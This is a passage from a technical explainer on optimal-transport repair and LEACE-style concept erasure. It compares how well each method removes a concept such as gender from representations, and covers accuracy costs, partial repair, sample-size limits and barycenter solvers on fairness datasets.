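Since the covariance matrices are diagonal, we can apply the one-dimensional recipe to each coordinate. (Here this is safe, because the coordinates are independent within each class.) Averaging the quantile functions of two bell curves averages their means and their standard deviations. The barycenter is therefore centered at (0, 0), with standard deviation 1 in x1 and (1 + 3)/2 = 2 in x2. The maps are:

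- Without the concept: (x1, x2) → (x1 + 1, 2·x2).
- With the concept: (x1, x2) → (x1 − 1, ⅔·x2).

In both classes, x1 moves by exactly 1, which adds 1 to the mean squared displacement. The standard deviation of x2 changes by 1, from 1 to 2 or from 3 to 2, which adds another 1, for a total of 2. Ablating x1 gives the same total, because the mean square of x1 is 2 (its variance within each class plus the square of its class mean).

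| Edit | Mean squared change | Total variation distance | Best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.77 | 89% |
| Ablation of x1 (identical to LEACE here) | 2 | 0.48 | 74% |
| Total repair | 2 | 0 | 50% |

The last two columns are linked by the identity. After ablation, for example, the lowest balanced error is (1 − 0.48)/2, or 26 percent.

Total repair preserves more than ablation for the same amount of movement because it treats the two classes differently. Ablation applies one rule to every input, so it can close the gap in x1 only by sending all points to the same value. This also removes the variation in x1 within each class, along with any useful information in it. Total repair keeps that variation by shifting one class to the right and the other to the left. But it requires each point's class label, which LEACE does not need once it has been fitted.

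The maps do not show what an input's representation would have been if the concept had been different. Repair sends the point (−1, 1) from the class without the concept and the point (1, 3) from the class with it to the same place, (0, 2), because they have the same position within their own classes. We can't infer from this whether adding the concept to the first input would have moved its representation to (1, 3). Simai and colleagues likewise criticize repair methods that align groups for not guaranteeing recovery of the true counterfactual. Independence from the concept doesn't require recovering the counterfactual, but someone using the maps to explain what the concept does to a representation would need it.

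Shifting and rescaling were enough here because a mean and a covariance matrix determine a normal distribution. Real representations need not be normal, but the same maps, computed from their means and covariances, still make those equal across classes. Quirke and Belrose prove that equal means and covariances guard against every quadratic predictor under a convex loss. A predictor that uses finer differences, such as one class being more lopsided than the other, can still beat the constant guess. More generally, matching all moments (average products of coordinates) up to degree N guards against polynomial predictors of degree N. Linear guardedness is the case N = 1.

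### The price of repair

Suppose someone wants to use the repaired representations for another task with a yes-or-no label Y, such as whether the person in a biography is a surgeon. Let η(x) be the probability that Y is "yes" given the original representation x, and let K be the Lipschitz constant of η, which is the most η can change per unit of distance. If K is small, nearby representations have nearly the same chance of a "yes", so moving them a little does little harm to the task.

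del Barrio and colleagues bound the price in these terms. If repair moves both groups to a common distribution ν by optimal-transport maps, the lowest attainable error rate on the task rises by at most

2√2 · K · √(π₀ W₂²(μ₀, ν) + π₁ W₂²(μ₁, ν)).

The expression under the last root is the average squared distance that repair moves a representation. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take the best classifier for the original data, which answers "yes" when η(x) is above 1/2, and apply it to the repaired vectors without retraining.
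2. Its answer for a given input changes only if the move from x to T(x) carries η across 1/2. The extra error is then |2η(x) − 1|, which is at most 2·|η(x) − η(T(x))|.
3. By the definition of K, this is at most 2K times the distance from x to T(x).
4. Averaging over inputs, and replacing the average distance with the root of the average squared distance, gives the bound. The best classifier for the repaired data does at least as well as the old one, so the bound covers it too.

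The preprint handles the two groups separately in the last step, which introduces the factor √2. Applying Jensen's inequality to all inputs at once gives the same bound with 2K in place of 2√2·K.

The main argument for choosing the barycenter is that it gives the lowest bound, since it is by definition the target that minimizes the expression under the root. Any common distribution would give independence, even a single point at the origin. For two groups, the minimum is π₀π₁W₂²(μ₀, μ₁), and the bound becomes 2√2·K·√(π₀π₁)·W₂(μ₀, μ₁), which is proportional to the distance between the groups, not to its square. The corresponding line in the preprint leaves out the square root and a factor of 2.

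In the two-class example, the average squared distance is 2, so the bound is 4K. If moving one unit changes the chance of a "yes" by at most 2 percentage points, the error rate rises by at most 8 points.

The theorem needs a condition that the preprint does not state. Its bound is valid if the concept label adds nothing to the prediction of Y once the original representation is known. The theorem allows η to depend on the group as well as on x, and it compares classifiers that use only the repaired vectors with one that uses both x and the group. But the proof applies this group-aware classifier to the repaired vectors, so it relies on a label that the theorem's classifiers do not have. When the concept itself helps to determine the answer, some loss is unavoidable however little the vectors move. For example, suppose the task is to predict the concept, and the representation is already independent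 of it. Repair moves nothing, so the bound is zero. Yet with two equally large groups, a classifier without the concept label is wrong half of the time, while one that has the label is never wrong.

It is also only an upper bound, and del Barrio and colleagues present it as a guideline for choosing the target. The distribution with the lowest bound may not have the lowest error, because the bound treats movement in every direction as equally harmful, and a task may depend on only a few directions. The bound can also be too loose to be useful in high dimensions. If a representation has 4,096 coordinates and each moves by 0.1, the total distance is 6.4. An error rate that starts below 1/2 can't rise by more than 1/2, so the bound is informative here only if K is below about 0.028.

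Xu and Strohmer also defend the barycenter with an argument about information. When the groups have densities, anyone who knows the concept label can undo the optimal map, so the repaired vector and the label together contain all the information in the original vector and the label. No other edit that achieves independence can retain more in this sense. But their theorem also shows that every other reversible edit that achieves independence retains just as much. In the two-class example, moving both classes to a standard normal distribution would also be reversible, but the mean squared distance moved would be 3 instead of 2. The information argument therefore supports reversible repair in general, and the case for the barycenter in particular still depends on how far the points move.

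### The price in an experiment

del Barrio and colleagues measured the price on Adult Income, a dataset for predicting whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. They trained two classifiers on five numerical attributes, such as age and hours worked, and then repaired a test sample of 2,500 people with respect to gender. Before repair, both classifiers predicted a high income about half as often for women as for men.

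The sample contained different numbers of men and women, so they could not be matched one to one. The repair therefore split each person into several weighted copies, which made the repaired groups match exactly. Afterward, logistic regression and a random forest, a nonlinear classifier built from many decision trees, each predicted high incomes equally often for women and men. Logistic regression's error rate barely changed, going from 20.6 to 20.8 percent, but the random forest's rose from 16.8 to 20.5 percent. Repairing the five attributes one at a time gave higher error rates, 21.3 and 21.5 percent, and the predictions still differed somewhat between the sexes.

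The repair used the gender of everyone in the test sample, so the equal rates follow from the construction and aren't evidence that the repair would work on new people. The error rates are more informative, but they come from classifiers trained on unrepaired data, whereas the theorem concerns the best possible classifier for the repaired data. Retraining on the repaired data might have recovered some of the random forest's lost accuracy.

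### Repairing only the output

Optimal transport can also repair a model's predictions without changing its inputs or representations. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) classes this as postprocessing and the repair of inputs or representations as preprocessing, and the two protect different things.

*Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) proves that applying the quantile recipe to the original predictions gives the most accurate predictions whose distribution is the same in both groups. The paper uses salary prediction as an example. Suppose a quarter of candidates belong to a minority, and the model predicts $40,000 for a minority candidate at the 70th percentile of their group and $50,000 for a majority candidate at the 70th percentile of theirs. After repair, both get a prediction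 of 0.25 × 40,000 + 0.75 × 50,000 = $47,500. Like the repair of representations, this procedure requires knowing which group each candidate belongs to.

The price is known exactly in this setting. Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, show that if the best unrestricted predictions have a density in each group, making them independent of the group raises the mean squared error by

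π₀ W₂²(μ₀, ν) + π₁ W₂²(μ₁, ν),

where μ₀ and μ₁ are now the distributions of those predictions and ν is their barycenter. No independent predictor can do better. If the two groups' predictions differ by $10,000 at every rank, the repaired predictions differ from the originals by about $4,330 in root mean square. There is no Lipschitz constant in the formula, because the quantity being moved is the prediction itself. For yes-or-no decisions the theory is less complete. The 2020 review by del Barrio and colleagues describes a general lower bound on the loss of accuracy as an unsolved problem.

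Output repair is easier because the output is usually a single number, so computing the barycenter requires only sorting. It guarantees only that the repaired score, and any decision based on that score alone, is independent of the concept. Two scores repaired separately may still reveal the concept in combination, as the two coordinates of the four clusters do. Output repair also leaves the model's representations unchanged. If a developer repaired a classifier's score for "surgeon" in the biography example, that score would no longer depend on gender, but a new probe trained on BERT's vectors would recover gender as easily as before.

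## How much of the transport guarantee is left when the match is only approximate?

Total repair puts every predictor at chance only if both groups end up with exactly the same distribution, and in practice they rarely do. A developer may move points only part of the way to preserve accuracy, match only the means and covariances, or compute the map from a sample that differs from later inputs. Repair reduces the Wasserstein distance between the groups, but the best predictor's accuracy depends on their total variation distance. The remaining mismatch can therefore be small in Wasserstein distance and still let a predictor identify the concept perfectly.

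### Moving every point part of the way

Feldman and colleagues proposed partial repair as a compromise between fairness and accuracy. Their version, called geometric repair, moves every point the same fraction λ of the way to its destination:

x → (1 − λ)x + λT_s(x),

where T_s is the optimal-transport map from group s to the barycenter. Setting λ to 0 leaves the data unchanged, and setting it to 1 gives total repair.

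del Barrio and colleagues give an example in which this achieves almost nothing until λ is close to 1. Suppose a representation is a single number, spread evenly over the interval [2, 3] for inputs without the concept and over [−3, −2] for inputs with it. If the groups are equally large, their barycenter is spread evenly over [−½, ½], so total repair shifts each group by 2.5. With λ = 0.8, each group shifts by 2, and the groups then occupy [0, 1] and [−1, 0]. The Wasserstein distance between them has fallen from 5 to 1, but the sign of the number still reveals the concept every time.

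| Repair | Without the concept | With the concept | Wasserstein distance | Total variation distance | Best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | [2, 3] | [−3, −2] | 5 | 1 | 100% |
| Geometric, λ = 0.8 | [0, 1] | [−1, 0] | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Geometric, λ = 0.9 | [−0.25, 0.75] | [−0.75, 0.25] | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% |
| Random, λ = 0.8 | 80% in [−½, ½], 20% in [2, 3] | 80% in [−½, ½], 20% in [−3, −2] | 1 | 0.2 | 60% |
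| Total | [−½, ½] | [−½, ½] | 0 | 0 | 50% |

(The Wasserstein distance in the table is the first-order one, W₁, which averages the distances themselves instead of their squares. For the rows in which one group is a shifted copy of the other, W₁ and W₂ are equal.)

The farther apart the groups start, the larger λ must be before the concept stops being perfectly predictable. If they started at [50, 51] and [−51, −50], they would not begin to overlap until λ exceeded 100/101, or about 99 percent.

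Both distances can be defined by pairing each input in one group with an input in the other. Total variation distance is the smallest share of pairs, over all possible pairings, whose inputs differ at all. Wasserstein distance also depends on how far apart the paired inputs are. Moving them closer together therefore reduces the Wasserstein distance immediately, but reduces the total variation distance only once the groups begin to overlap.

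Partial direction ablation is weaker still. Subtracting only 80 percent of each representation's component along the mean difference leaves a fifth of it, which a later layer can multiply by five to recover the original exactly. The total variation distance therefore doesn't change until the whole component is gone.

Geometric repair works better when the groups already overlap before repair. In the two-class example with normal distributions, the total variation distance before repair is 0.77. With λ = 0.8, the class means are 0.4 apart, and the standard deviations of x2 are 1.8 and 2.2 instead of 1 and 3. The total variation distance is then between 0.16 and 0.26, so the best balanced accuracy falls from 89 percent to between 58 and 63 percent. How well a predictor can do after repair depends on the original overlap as well as on λ, so anyone relying on geometric repair has to know both.

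### Repairing only some of the points

del Barrio and colleagues propose random repair as an alternative. For each input, it makes an independent random draw, repairs the representation fully with probability λ, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. They prove that the total variation distance afterward is at most 1 − λ.

Writing out the two distributions gives a sharper result. Each group's distribution is now a mixture, λν + (1 − λ)μ_s, where ν is the barycenter and μ_s is the group's original distribution. The λν term is the same in both groups and cancels when we subtract one distribution from the other, so the new total variation distance is exactly 1 − λ times the old one. In the interval example, random repair with λ = 0.8 reduces the distance from 1 to 0.2, so the best balanced accuracy is 60 percent.

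Geometric and random repair with the same λ move points by the same average distance, here 2, and leave the groups equally far apart in W₁. Geometric repair moves every point a little less than necessary, while random repair moves most points all the way, which makes its mean squared distance larger (5 instead of 4).

The 60 percent is an average over repaired and unrepaired inputs. A predictor can do no better than chance on the repaired points, but it identifies the unrepaired fifth with certainty because they lie far outside [−½, ½]. Random repair is therefore a poor choice for protecting each individual input. If the same input passes through the model ten times, with a new random draw each time, it has an 89 percent chance of going unrepaired at least once.

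Under random repair, a fixed classifier's error rate on another task is the weighted average of its error rates on the original data and the totally repaired data, with weights 1 − λ and λ.

del Barrio and colleagues compared the two versions on the Adult Income data, using the classifiers that they had trained to predict high incomes before repair. They measured disparate impact, which is the rate of favorable predictions for women divided by the rate for men. A value of 1 means equal rates, and a common legal rule of thumb in the United States requires at least 0.8. For logistic regression, random repair met their criterion for 0.8 at λ = 0.3 with an error rate of 20.7 percent, whereas geometric repair needed λ = 0.55 and had an error rate of 21.4 percent. For the random forest, both needed λ = 0.5, with error rates of 19.3 percent for random repair and 20.8 percent for geometric repair.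 At larger values of λ, however, geometric repair made the forest's predictions fairer than random repair did.

This is evidence that random repair can preserve more accuracy at a given level of fairness. It is weaker evidence about whether gender can be recovered, because the experiment examined the decisions of two income classifiers and did not train a predictor to guess gender.

### What a small Wasserstein distance does limit

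A small Wasserstein distance constrains predictors whose output changes slowly. Let f be a predictor with Lipschitz constant L, so that moving a representation by one unit changes f by at most L. Then

|E[f(X) | Z = 1] − E[f(X) | Z = 0]| ≤ L · W₁(μ₀, μ₁).

The proof pairs the inputs of the two groups using the transport plan with the smallest average distance, which is W₁. The outputs for a pair differ by at most L times the distance between its points, and averaging over the pairs gives the bound. The bound also holds with W₂ in place of W₁, because an average distance never exceeds the square root of the average squared distance.

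After geometric repair with λ = 0.8 in the interval example, W₁ is 1. Suppose a predictor answers "absent" with a probability that rises linearly from 0 at −5 to 1 at 5. Its slope is 0.1, so the average probabilities for the two groups differ by at most 0.1 (slope times W₁), and its balanced accuracy is at most 55 percent. If the probability instead rises from 0 to 1 between −0.05 and 0.05, the slope is 10 and the balanced accuracy is almost 99 percent. The bound on the difference is then 10, which has no effect because probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

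A Wasserstein distance is therefore hard to interpret without a limit on L. Dividing every representation by 100 makes the distance 100 times smaller, but a predictor can compensate by multiplying its weights by 100. The bound is most useful for computations that stay fixed, such as the model's existing layers, if someone can establish how sensitive they are. A newly trained predictor may have a much larger L. The bound also concerns averages over the two groups' distributions, so it doesn't cover inputs an adversary has chosen.

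Adding random noise after repair can turn a small Wasserstein distance into a guarantee against every predictor, because noise makes nearby points hard to tell apart. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, the total variation distance is at most W₁/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.4·W₁/σ. In the interval example with λ = 0.8, noise with σ = 1 would limit the best balanced accuracy to 70 percent. The noise also adds σ² to the mean squared change for each coordinate, so the total added grows with dimension and reaches 768 for 768 coordinates with σ = 1.

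### Matching means and covariances only

Transport repair is more manageable if the edit uses only each group's mean and covariance, as the explicit map for normal distributions does. Its target is the barycenter of the normal distributions with those means and covariances, whose mean is the weighted average of the group means. The target covariance matrix S is the positive definite solution of

S = π₀(S^(1/2) Σ₀ S^(1/2))^(1/2) + π₁(S^(1/2) Σ₁ S^(1/2))^(1/2),

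where Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the group covariances. In general there is no direct formula for S, but an iterative algorithm finds it.

Quirke and Belrose prove that this edit, which they call QLEACE, gives the groups equal means and covariances with the least possible movement, whatever the shapes of their distributions. The proof relies on the fact that transporting one distribution onto another takes at least as much movement as transporting the normal distributions with the same means and covariances onto each other. The explicit map attains this lower bound whenever it is used only to match means and covariances.

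If the groups are normally distributed, the edit makes the representation independent of the concept. Otherwise, it guards only against quadratic predictors, which compute a weighted sum of the coordinates, their squares and their pairwise products. This is the N = 2 case of Quirke and Belrose's theorem that equal moments up to order N guard against polynomials of degree N.

We can derive the theorem from the one behind LEACE. Suppose we collect all products of up to N coordinates into a longer vector. A polynomial of degree N is then a linear predictor on this vector. Two groups have equal moments up to order N exactly when their longer vectors have equal averages, which is what linear guardedness requires. For cross-entropy loss, the converse also holds, so if no polynomial of degree N beats the best constant guess, the moments up to order N must be equal.

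A small example shows how much information about a concept can remain when only the means and variances match. Suppose a representation without the concept is 1 or −1, each with probability ½. With the concept, it is 0 with probability ½ and √2 or −√2 with probability ¼ each. Both groups have mean 0 and variance 1, so QLEACE changes nothing. Their third moments are also equal, so no cubic polynomial helps predict the concept under a convex loss. But the two groups have no values in common. The fourth-degree polynomial (x² − 1)² equals 0 for every input without the concept and 1 for every input with it, and a small neural network can also separate the groups.

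Matching more moments soon becomes impractical. A representation with 768 coordinates, as in the base version of BERT, has 768 means, 295,296 distinct second-order moments and about 76 million distinct third-order moments. A network can also still learn the differences that remain after low-order moments are matched, as some of Quirke and Belrose's image classifiers did.

The number of conditions is a problem for transport repair in general. *The Monge Optimal Transport Barycenter Problem with Adaptive Features* (2026) expresses independence as a list of conditions: every function of the representation must be uncorrelated with every function of the concept label. With a finite sample, a method can impose these conditions only for limited families of functions. For a binary concept, it chooses a family of functions of the representation and makes the average of each function equal in the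 two groups. LEACE does this for linear functions and QLEACE for quadratic ones. A practical transport method can use a richer family, but its guarantee still depends on which functions that family includes.

### How many samples a repair needs

Even LEACE is only approximate on new inputs, where the squared difference between the group averages scales with d/n. Here d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of examples used for fitting. For 768 dimensions and 10,000 examples, d/n is about 0.08.

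The constant factor also matters, because when the groups are equally large, each average comes from only half of the examples. For a concept with a strong signal, the squared difference between the averages in whitened coordinates is about 4d/n, or 0.31, which corresponds to a gap of 0.55 standard deviations. If both groups are normal with the same covariance, the best linear rule would have a balanced accuracy of 61 percent. With a million examples, that figure falls to 51 percent. Training a probe means estimating the rule's direction from data, so a probe trained on a small sample would usually do worse.

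Learning a whole distribution is much harder than learning its average. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) compares the two problems. For bounded vectors, the squared error of a sample average falls as 1/n regardless of dimension. (The figure for LEACE depends on dimension because whitened vectors have variance 1 in each of d directions, so their average squared length grows with d.) The Wasserstein distance between a sample and the distribution it came from shrinks far more slowly in high dimensions, and in general no better rate is possible.

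The Wasserstein distance between a distribution and a sample of n points from it classically shrinks at the rate n^(−1/d), where d is the dimension. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, proved bounds that hold for every sample size and dimension. *Causal Partial Identification via Conditional Optimal Transport* (2025) restates them explicitly. In more than four dimensions, the expected squared W₂ distance is at most a constant times n^(−2/d), plus a term that depends on how often extreme values occur. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, showed that W₁ shrinks at exactly the rate n^(−1/d) for a distribution that fills all d dimensions.

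The exponent comes from a counting argument. If we divide a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 into n equal cubic cells, each cell has sides of length n^(−1/d). To halve that length, we need 2^d times as many cells, and roughly 2^d times as many samples to fill them. For d = 768, 2^d has 232 digits, and going from 10,000 samples to 10 million lowers n^(−1/d) only from 0.988 to 0.979.

A repair map can therefore fit the sample perfectly and still be badly wrong. Suppose both groups already have the same distribution, a standard normal in 768 dimensions, so the correct repair is to do nothing. If we draw 10,000 points from each group, two random points are about 39 units apart, and even the closest of 10,000 candidates is typically about 36 units away. Transport between the samples would pair each point with a nearly unrelated one and move both to the midpoint. The repaired samples would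 match exactly but would have lost about 40 percent of their variance.

The plain rate assumes nothing about the data except limits on its tails, so structure in the data can improve it. For example, representations may lie close to a surface of much lower dimension. *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance* (Fournier, 2022) discusses bounds that depend on the dimension of the distribution instead of the number of coordinates. If that dimension were 20, going from 10,000 to 10 million samples would lower n^(−1/d) from 0.63 to 0.45, a useful but still slow improvement.

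Smoothness of the transport map also helps. *Minimax estimation of smooth optimal transport maps* (2019) shows that for a map with α bounded derivatives, the best attainable mean squared error falls roughly as n^(−2α/(d + 2α − 2)). With 768 dimensions and two derivatives, the exponent is about 0.005, twice the exponent in the classical rate for squared distance but still tiny. The map would need 383 bounded derivatives for its squared error to fall as fast as 1/√n. The map for normal distributions avoids this problem, but it relies on the much stronger assumption that only means and covariances matter. Errors in estimating these fall as 1/√n, although 10,000 examples are few for estimating 295,296 second-order moments.

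The match can also be measured with a weaker distance than Wasserstein. *Convergence of Empirical Measures for i.i.d. samples in W^(−α,p)* (2025) compares distributions using smoother test functions and obtains an error of order 1/√n, multiplied by a constant that depends on the dimension. A realistic amount of data may therefore be enough to show that smooth predictors gain little from the repaired representation, but it provides much weaker evidence about predictors that respond to fine detail.

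Total variation distance is the hardest of these quantities to check. A finite sample always has total variation distance 1 from a distribution with a density, because the sample puts all its mass on finitely many points, which have probability zero under that distribution. In practice, researchers train a predictor and measure its accuracy on new inputs, which can show that the concept is recoverable but not that it isn't.

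### Applying a fitted repair to new inputs

A transport plan between two samples also doesn't specify where to move a point outside them. It can send a point in the sample to several destinations, which is why del Barrio and colleagues' exact repair split people into weighted copies. They also tried averaging each person's copies, which keeps one vector per person but no longer gives the groups the same distribution.

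This shortcut preserves the linear guarantee on the sample, because averaging the copies of a point does not change its group's average, and the two groups had equal averages before the step. Other differences between the groups can return. On the Adult data, disparate impact was 0.94 for logistic regression and 1.10 for the random forest, compared with 1 for the exact version, though both confidence intervals included 1. The error rates were 21.8 and 22.7 percent, about 1 and 2 percentage points higher than with the exact version.

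The simplest way to handle new points is to add them to the old data and solve the whole transport problem again, which takes a lot of computation if inputs keep arriving. De-Diego, Gordaliza and López-Fidalgo (2025), in *A Proposal of Smooth Interpolation to Optimal Transport for Restoring Biased Data*, instead extend the map to points between the sampled ones. Their method first divides the space into regions and sends every point in a region to the same destination. It then smooths the jumps between regions without changing where the sampled points go. Both steps preserve cyclical monotonicity, the property of optimal maps that generalizes keeping points in order on a line.

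The extension lets researchers fit a repair on training data and test it on held-out data, which is fairer than repairing the test sample with its own labels. De-Diego and colleagues report satisfactory results on simulated data and on a German credit-risk dataset. Their approach assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the old ones. It also can't supply information that the sample lacks, so the limits on learning a map in many dimensions still apply.

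Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024), in *Optimal Transport for Fairness*, address a related problem, in which only a small part of a large archive has labels for the protected attribute. They estimate each group's distribution from the labeled part, compute transport plans on an interpolated grid of values, and apply the plans to the rest of the archive. They aim to make the data independent of the protected attribute within each level of another attribute, such as education, because they want to leave differences in education itself untouched. In experiments on simulated data and the Adult Income dataset, the method greatly reduced this dependence in data not used to design the repair.

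The repair method also requires the archive and the labeled data to come from the same unchanging population, and the group of every archived record must be known or estimated before repair. If the estimate is wrong, the record gets the other group's map. In the interval example, total repair would then move a point in [2, 3] into [4.5, 5.5], farther from the barycenter than it started. LEACE avoids this failure because it applies the same function to every input.

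### Barycenter solvers on fairness data

Many algorithms approximate barycenters when computing them exactly would take too much computation. In *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters Through Flow Matching*, Montesuma (2026) compared 13 of them, including a new method called BaryFM, on four fairness datasets. For each algorithm, Montesuma repaired the data toward the barycenter, trained a logistic regression on the result, and measured accuracy and disparate impact, this time defined as the rate of favorable predictions for the other groups relative to a favored group.

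The table gives results for some of the solvers on three datasets. The protected attribute is gender in Adult Income, race in COMPAS, which covers reoffending, and combinations of gender and race in NLSY, a long-running US survey. The fourth dataset, about credit, had a disparate impact of 0.97 before repair, so there was little to fix.

| Solver | Adult: accuracy | Adult: disparate impact | COMPAS: disparate impact | NLSY: disparate impact |
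|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 80.8% | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Discrete solver | 78.8% | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| Gradient flow | 78.7% | 1.03 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| BaryFM | 79.7% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Normalizing flow | 80.5% | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian mixtures | 80.7% | 0.60 | 1.05 | 0.88 |
| Input-convex networks (NWBU) | 80.9% | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

On Adult, only four of the 13 solvers had an average disparate impact within 0.1 of the ideal value of 1. Five stayed below 0.8, and two of those did no better than leaving the data unchanged. Solvers that worked directly with sample points, such as the discrete solver and the method from *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation*, came close to equal rates but lost about two points of accuracy. Neural-network solvers tended to preserve accuracy but leave what Montesuma calls a residual fairness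 gap. They may have kept some of that accuracy because they repaired the data less.

Repairs can also be unreliable even when the average is near 1. BaryFM averaged 1.01 on Adult, but its standard deviation across runs was 0.17, compared with 0.01 for the discrete solver. An individual BaryFM run could easily end up at 0.85 or 1.18.

Montesuma traces the errors of these solvers to approximation. Many process the data in small batches. Some blur the transport plan to make it easier to compute, stop an iterative procedure early, or replace a continuous movement with a limited number of steps. These errors don't weaken the guarantee if the solver sends both groups to the same wrong distribution. The result is still independent of the concept, though points may move farther than necessary. The concept becomes recoverable when the errors differ between groups, as when one group stops slightly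 short of the target and the other overshoots it. A solver's distance from the true barycenter, a common measure of quality, does not distinguish between these cases.

BaryFM moves points gradually, so Montesuma could also measure disparate impact partway through the repair. Disparate impact generally improved as the points moved, while accuracy declined. As the interval example shows, this improvement need not mean that the protected attribute is being removed. An income classifier's decisions can become more equal while gender remains perfectly predictable from the same data. The benchmark trained only logistic regressions, and only to predict outcomes such as income, so it did not test whether the protected attribute could still be predicted. A solver could therefore achieve a disparate impact close to 1 and leave differences in spread or shape from which a nonlinear predictor could recover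 the protected attribute.

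## Why can an eraser that uses the concept label put information back?

LEACE applies the same function to every input, so by the data-processing inequality its output can't contain more information about the concept than the original representation did. Transport repair uses a different map for each concept label, so its output depends directly on the label and the inequality no longer applies. Total repair is still safe because it gives both groups exactly the same distribution. But if label-dependent maps match only some statistics, such as means and covariances, the remaining differences can reveal which map each input went through. This can make the concept easier to predict than it was from the original data.

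### A black-and-white pixel

Suppose a representation is a single pixel, either black (0) or white (1). It is white for 40 percent of inputs without the concept and 60 percent of inputs with it. The two groups are the same size. The best predictor labels white pixels "present" and black pixels "absent", and is right 60 percent of the time.

The smallest edit that equalizes the averages adds 0.1 to every input without the concept and subtracts 0.1 from every input with it. Both averages become 0.5, so the edit achieves linear guardedness. But a black pixel is now 0.1 without the concept and −0.1 with it, and a white pixel is 1.1 without it and 0.9 with it. The groups no longer share any values, so a predictor that learns these four values always identifies the concept correctly. The pixel carried about 0.03 bits of information about the concept before the edit and carries 1 bit, the maximum,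 after it.

| Edit | Without the concept | With the concept | Mean squared change | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (60%), 1 (40%) | 0 (40%), 1 (60%) | 0 | 60% |
| Shift each class | 0.1 (60%), 1.1 (40%) | −0.1 (40%), 0.9 (60%) | 0.01 | 100% |
| LEACE | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Total repair | 0 (40%), 0.5 (20%), 1 (40%) | 0 (40%), 0.5 (20%), 1 (40%) | 0.05 | 50% |

Total repair assigns gray to a third of the black pixels in the group without the concept and to a third of the white pixels in the group with it, and leaves the rest unchanged. It uses the label, as the shift does, but a gray pixel is equally likely to come from either group. Because there is only one coordinate, LEACE has to make every pixel the same.

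### Oracle LEACE and free-form LEACE

The shift in this example is an instance of Oracle LEACE, a label-dependent variant of LEACE that EleutherAI derived. If a share p of inputs have the concept, it is

x → x + (p − Z)δ.

Inputs without the concept move by pδ, and inputs with it move by (1 − p)δ in the opposite direction, so both group averages become equal to the overall average. The mean squared change is p(1 − p)‖δ‖², the smallest possible for any edit that achieves linear guardedness. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the mean squared change is 2 for ablation, 1.5 for LEACE and 1 for Oracle LEACE.

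Using the concept label doesn't always add information. In the example of two normal distributions with different spreads, Oracle LEACE shifts each class by 1 along x1. The two bell curves for x1 then coincide, and only the difference in spread along x2 remains. The best balanced accuracy is 74 percent, the same as after ablation, but the mean squared change is half as large.

Shifting causes a leak when the shifted distributions have sharp features that don't line up, such as the two exact values of the pixel. Representations in a language model can have such features too, since many models rescale each vector to a fixed length before it enters a layer, which puts all the vectors on one sphere. Applying Oracle LEACE at that point would move the two classes onto spheres with different centers, and a predictor could tell them apart by measuring distances from one center.

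EleutherAI warns against training deep networks on the output of Oracle LEACE. It reports, without figures, that in preliminary experiments networks trained from scratch on such data often became better at extracting the concept than networks trained on the original data. EleutherAI suspects that the method is most useful for editing the representations of a frozen model, which cannot adapt to the traces the edit leaves. This is plausible for the model's own later layers, but freezing the model offers no protection against someone who trains a new predictor on the edited vectors.

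EleutherAI later derived free-form LEACE, which replaces the label with its expected value given the representation. For a binary concept, this is the probability that an input with this representation has the concept. For such a concept, one formula covers all three versions of LEACE:

x → x − δ · p(1 − p)(g − p) / Var(g).

Oracle LEACE uses the label itself as g, free-form LEACE uses the probability, and ordinary LEACE uses the best linear estimate of the label. All three move points along the mean difference δ and differ only in how far they move each point. The mean squared change is p²(1 − p)²‖δ‖² / Var(g), so the edit gets smaller as g gets closer to the label.

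Free-form LEACE is a function of the representation alone, so, like ordinary LEACE, it cannot add information. In the pixel example, the probability is 0.4 for black and 0.6 for white, and the formula maps both to 0.5.

The main difficulty is estimating the probability, especially in high dimensions. EleutherAI suggests training a neural network on a large dataset to estimate it, but has applied the method only to a toy problem where the probability can be computed exactly. A network that had memorized the labels of its training inputs would return those labels as probabilities, which would turn free-form LEACE back into Oracle LEACE on those inputs. The network's training data therefore needs to be separate from the data to be edited.

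### Training networks on edited images

QLEACE applies a different affine map to each class to equalize their means and covariances, so it can also add information about the concept. In the pixel example, both groups already have a variance of 0.24, so QLEACE makes the same shift as Oracle LEACE and reveals the concept completely.

Quirke and Belrose tested how much this matters by training networks on edited images. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFARNet, two collections of small photographs sorted into classes, and SVHN, which contains street photographs of house numbers. They erased the image's class and then trained networks to predict it, so any success at classification meant that the network had recovered the erased concept.

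Quirke and Belrose used prequential description length to measure how hard the classes are to learn. This is the amount of information needed to send the class labels to someone who already has the images and who trains a network on the labels as they arrive. The better the network predicts the next labels, the less information the sender has to supply. Quirke and Belrose compute the description length as the area under a learning curve, which plots the loss on validation images against the number of training images. A larger area means the classes are harder to learn.

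The table gives average description lengths on CIFAR-10, after Quirke and Belrose normalized each pixel to have mean 0 and variance 1. An MLP is a network of fully connected layers, LeNet is a small convolutional network, and ConvNeXt V2 and Swin V2 are more modern image classifiers.

| Network | Unedited | LEACE | ALF-QLEACE | Gradient-based edit | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 10.02 | 11.41 |
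| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.71 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 5.37 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.29 | 9.08 |

(The paper's caption labels these numbers as increases in description length. But an increase would be zero for unedited data, so they must be the description lengths themselves.)

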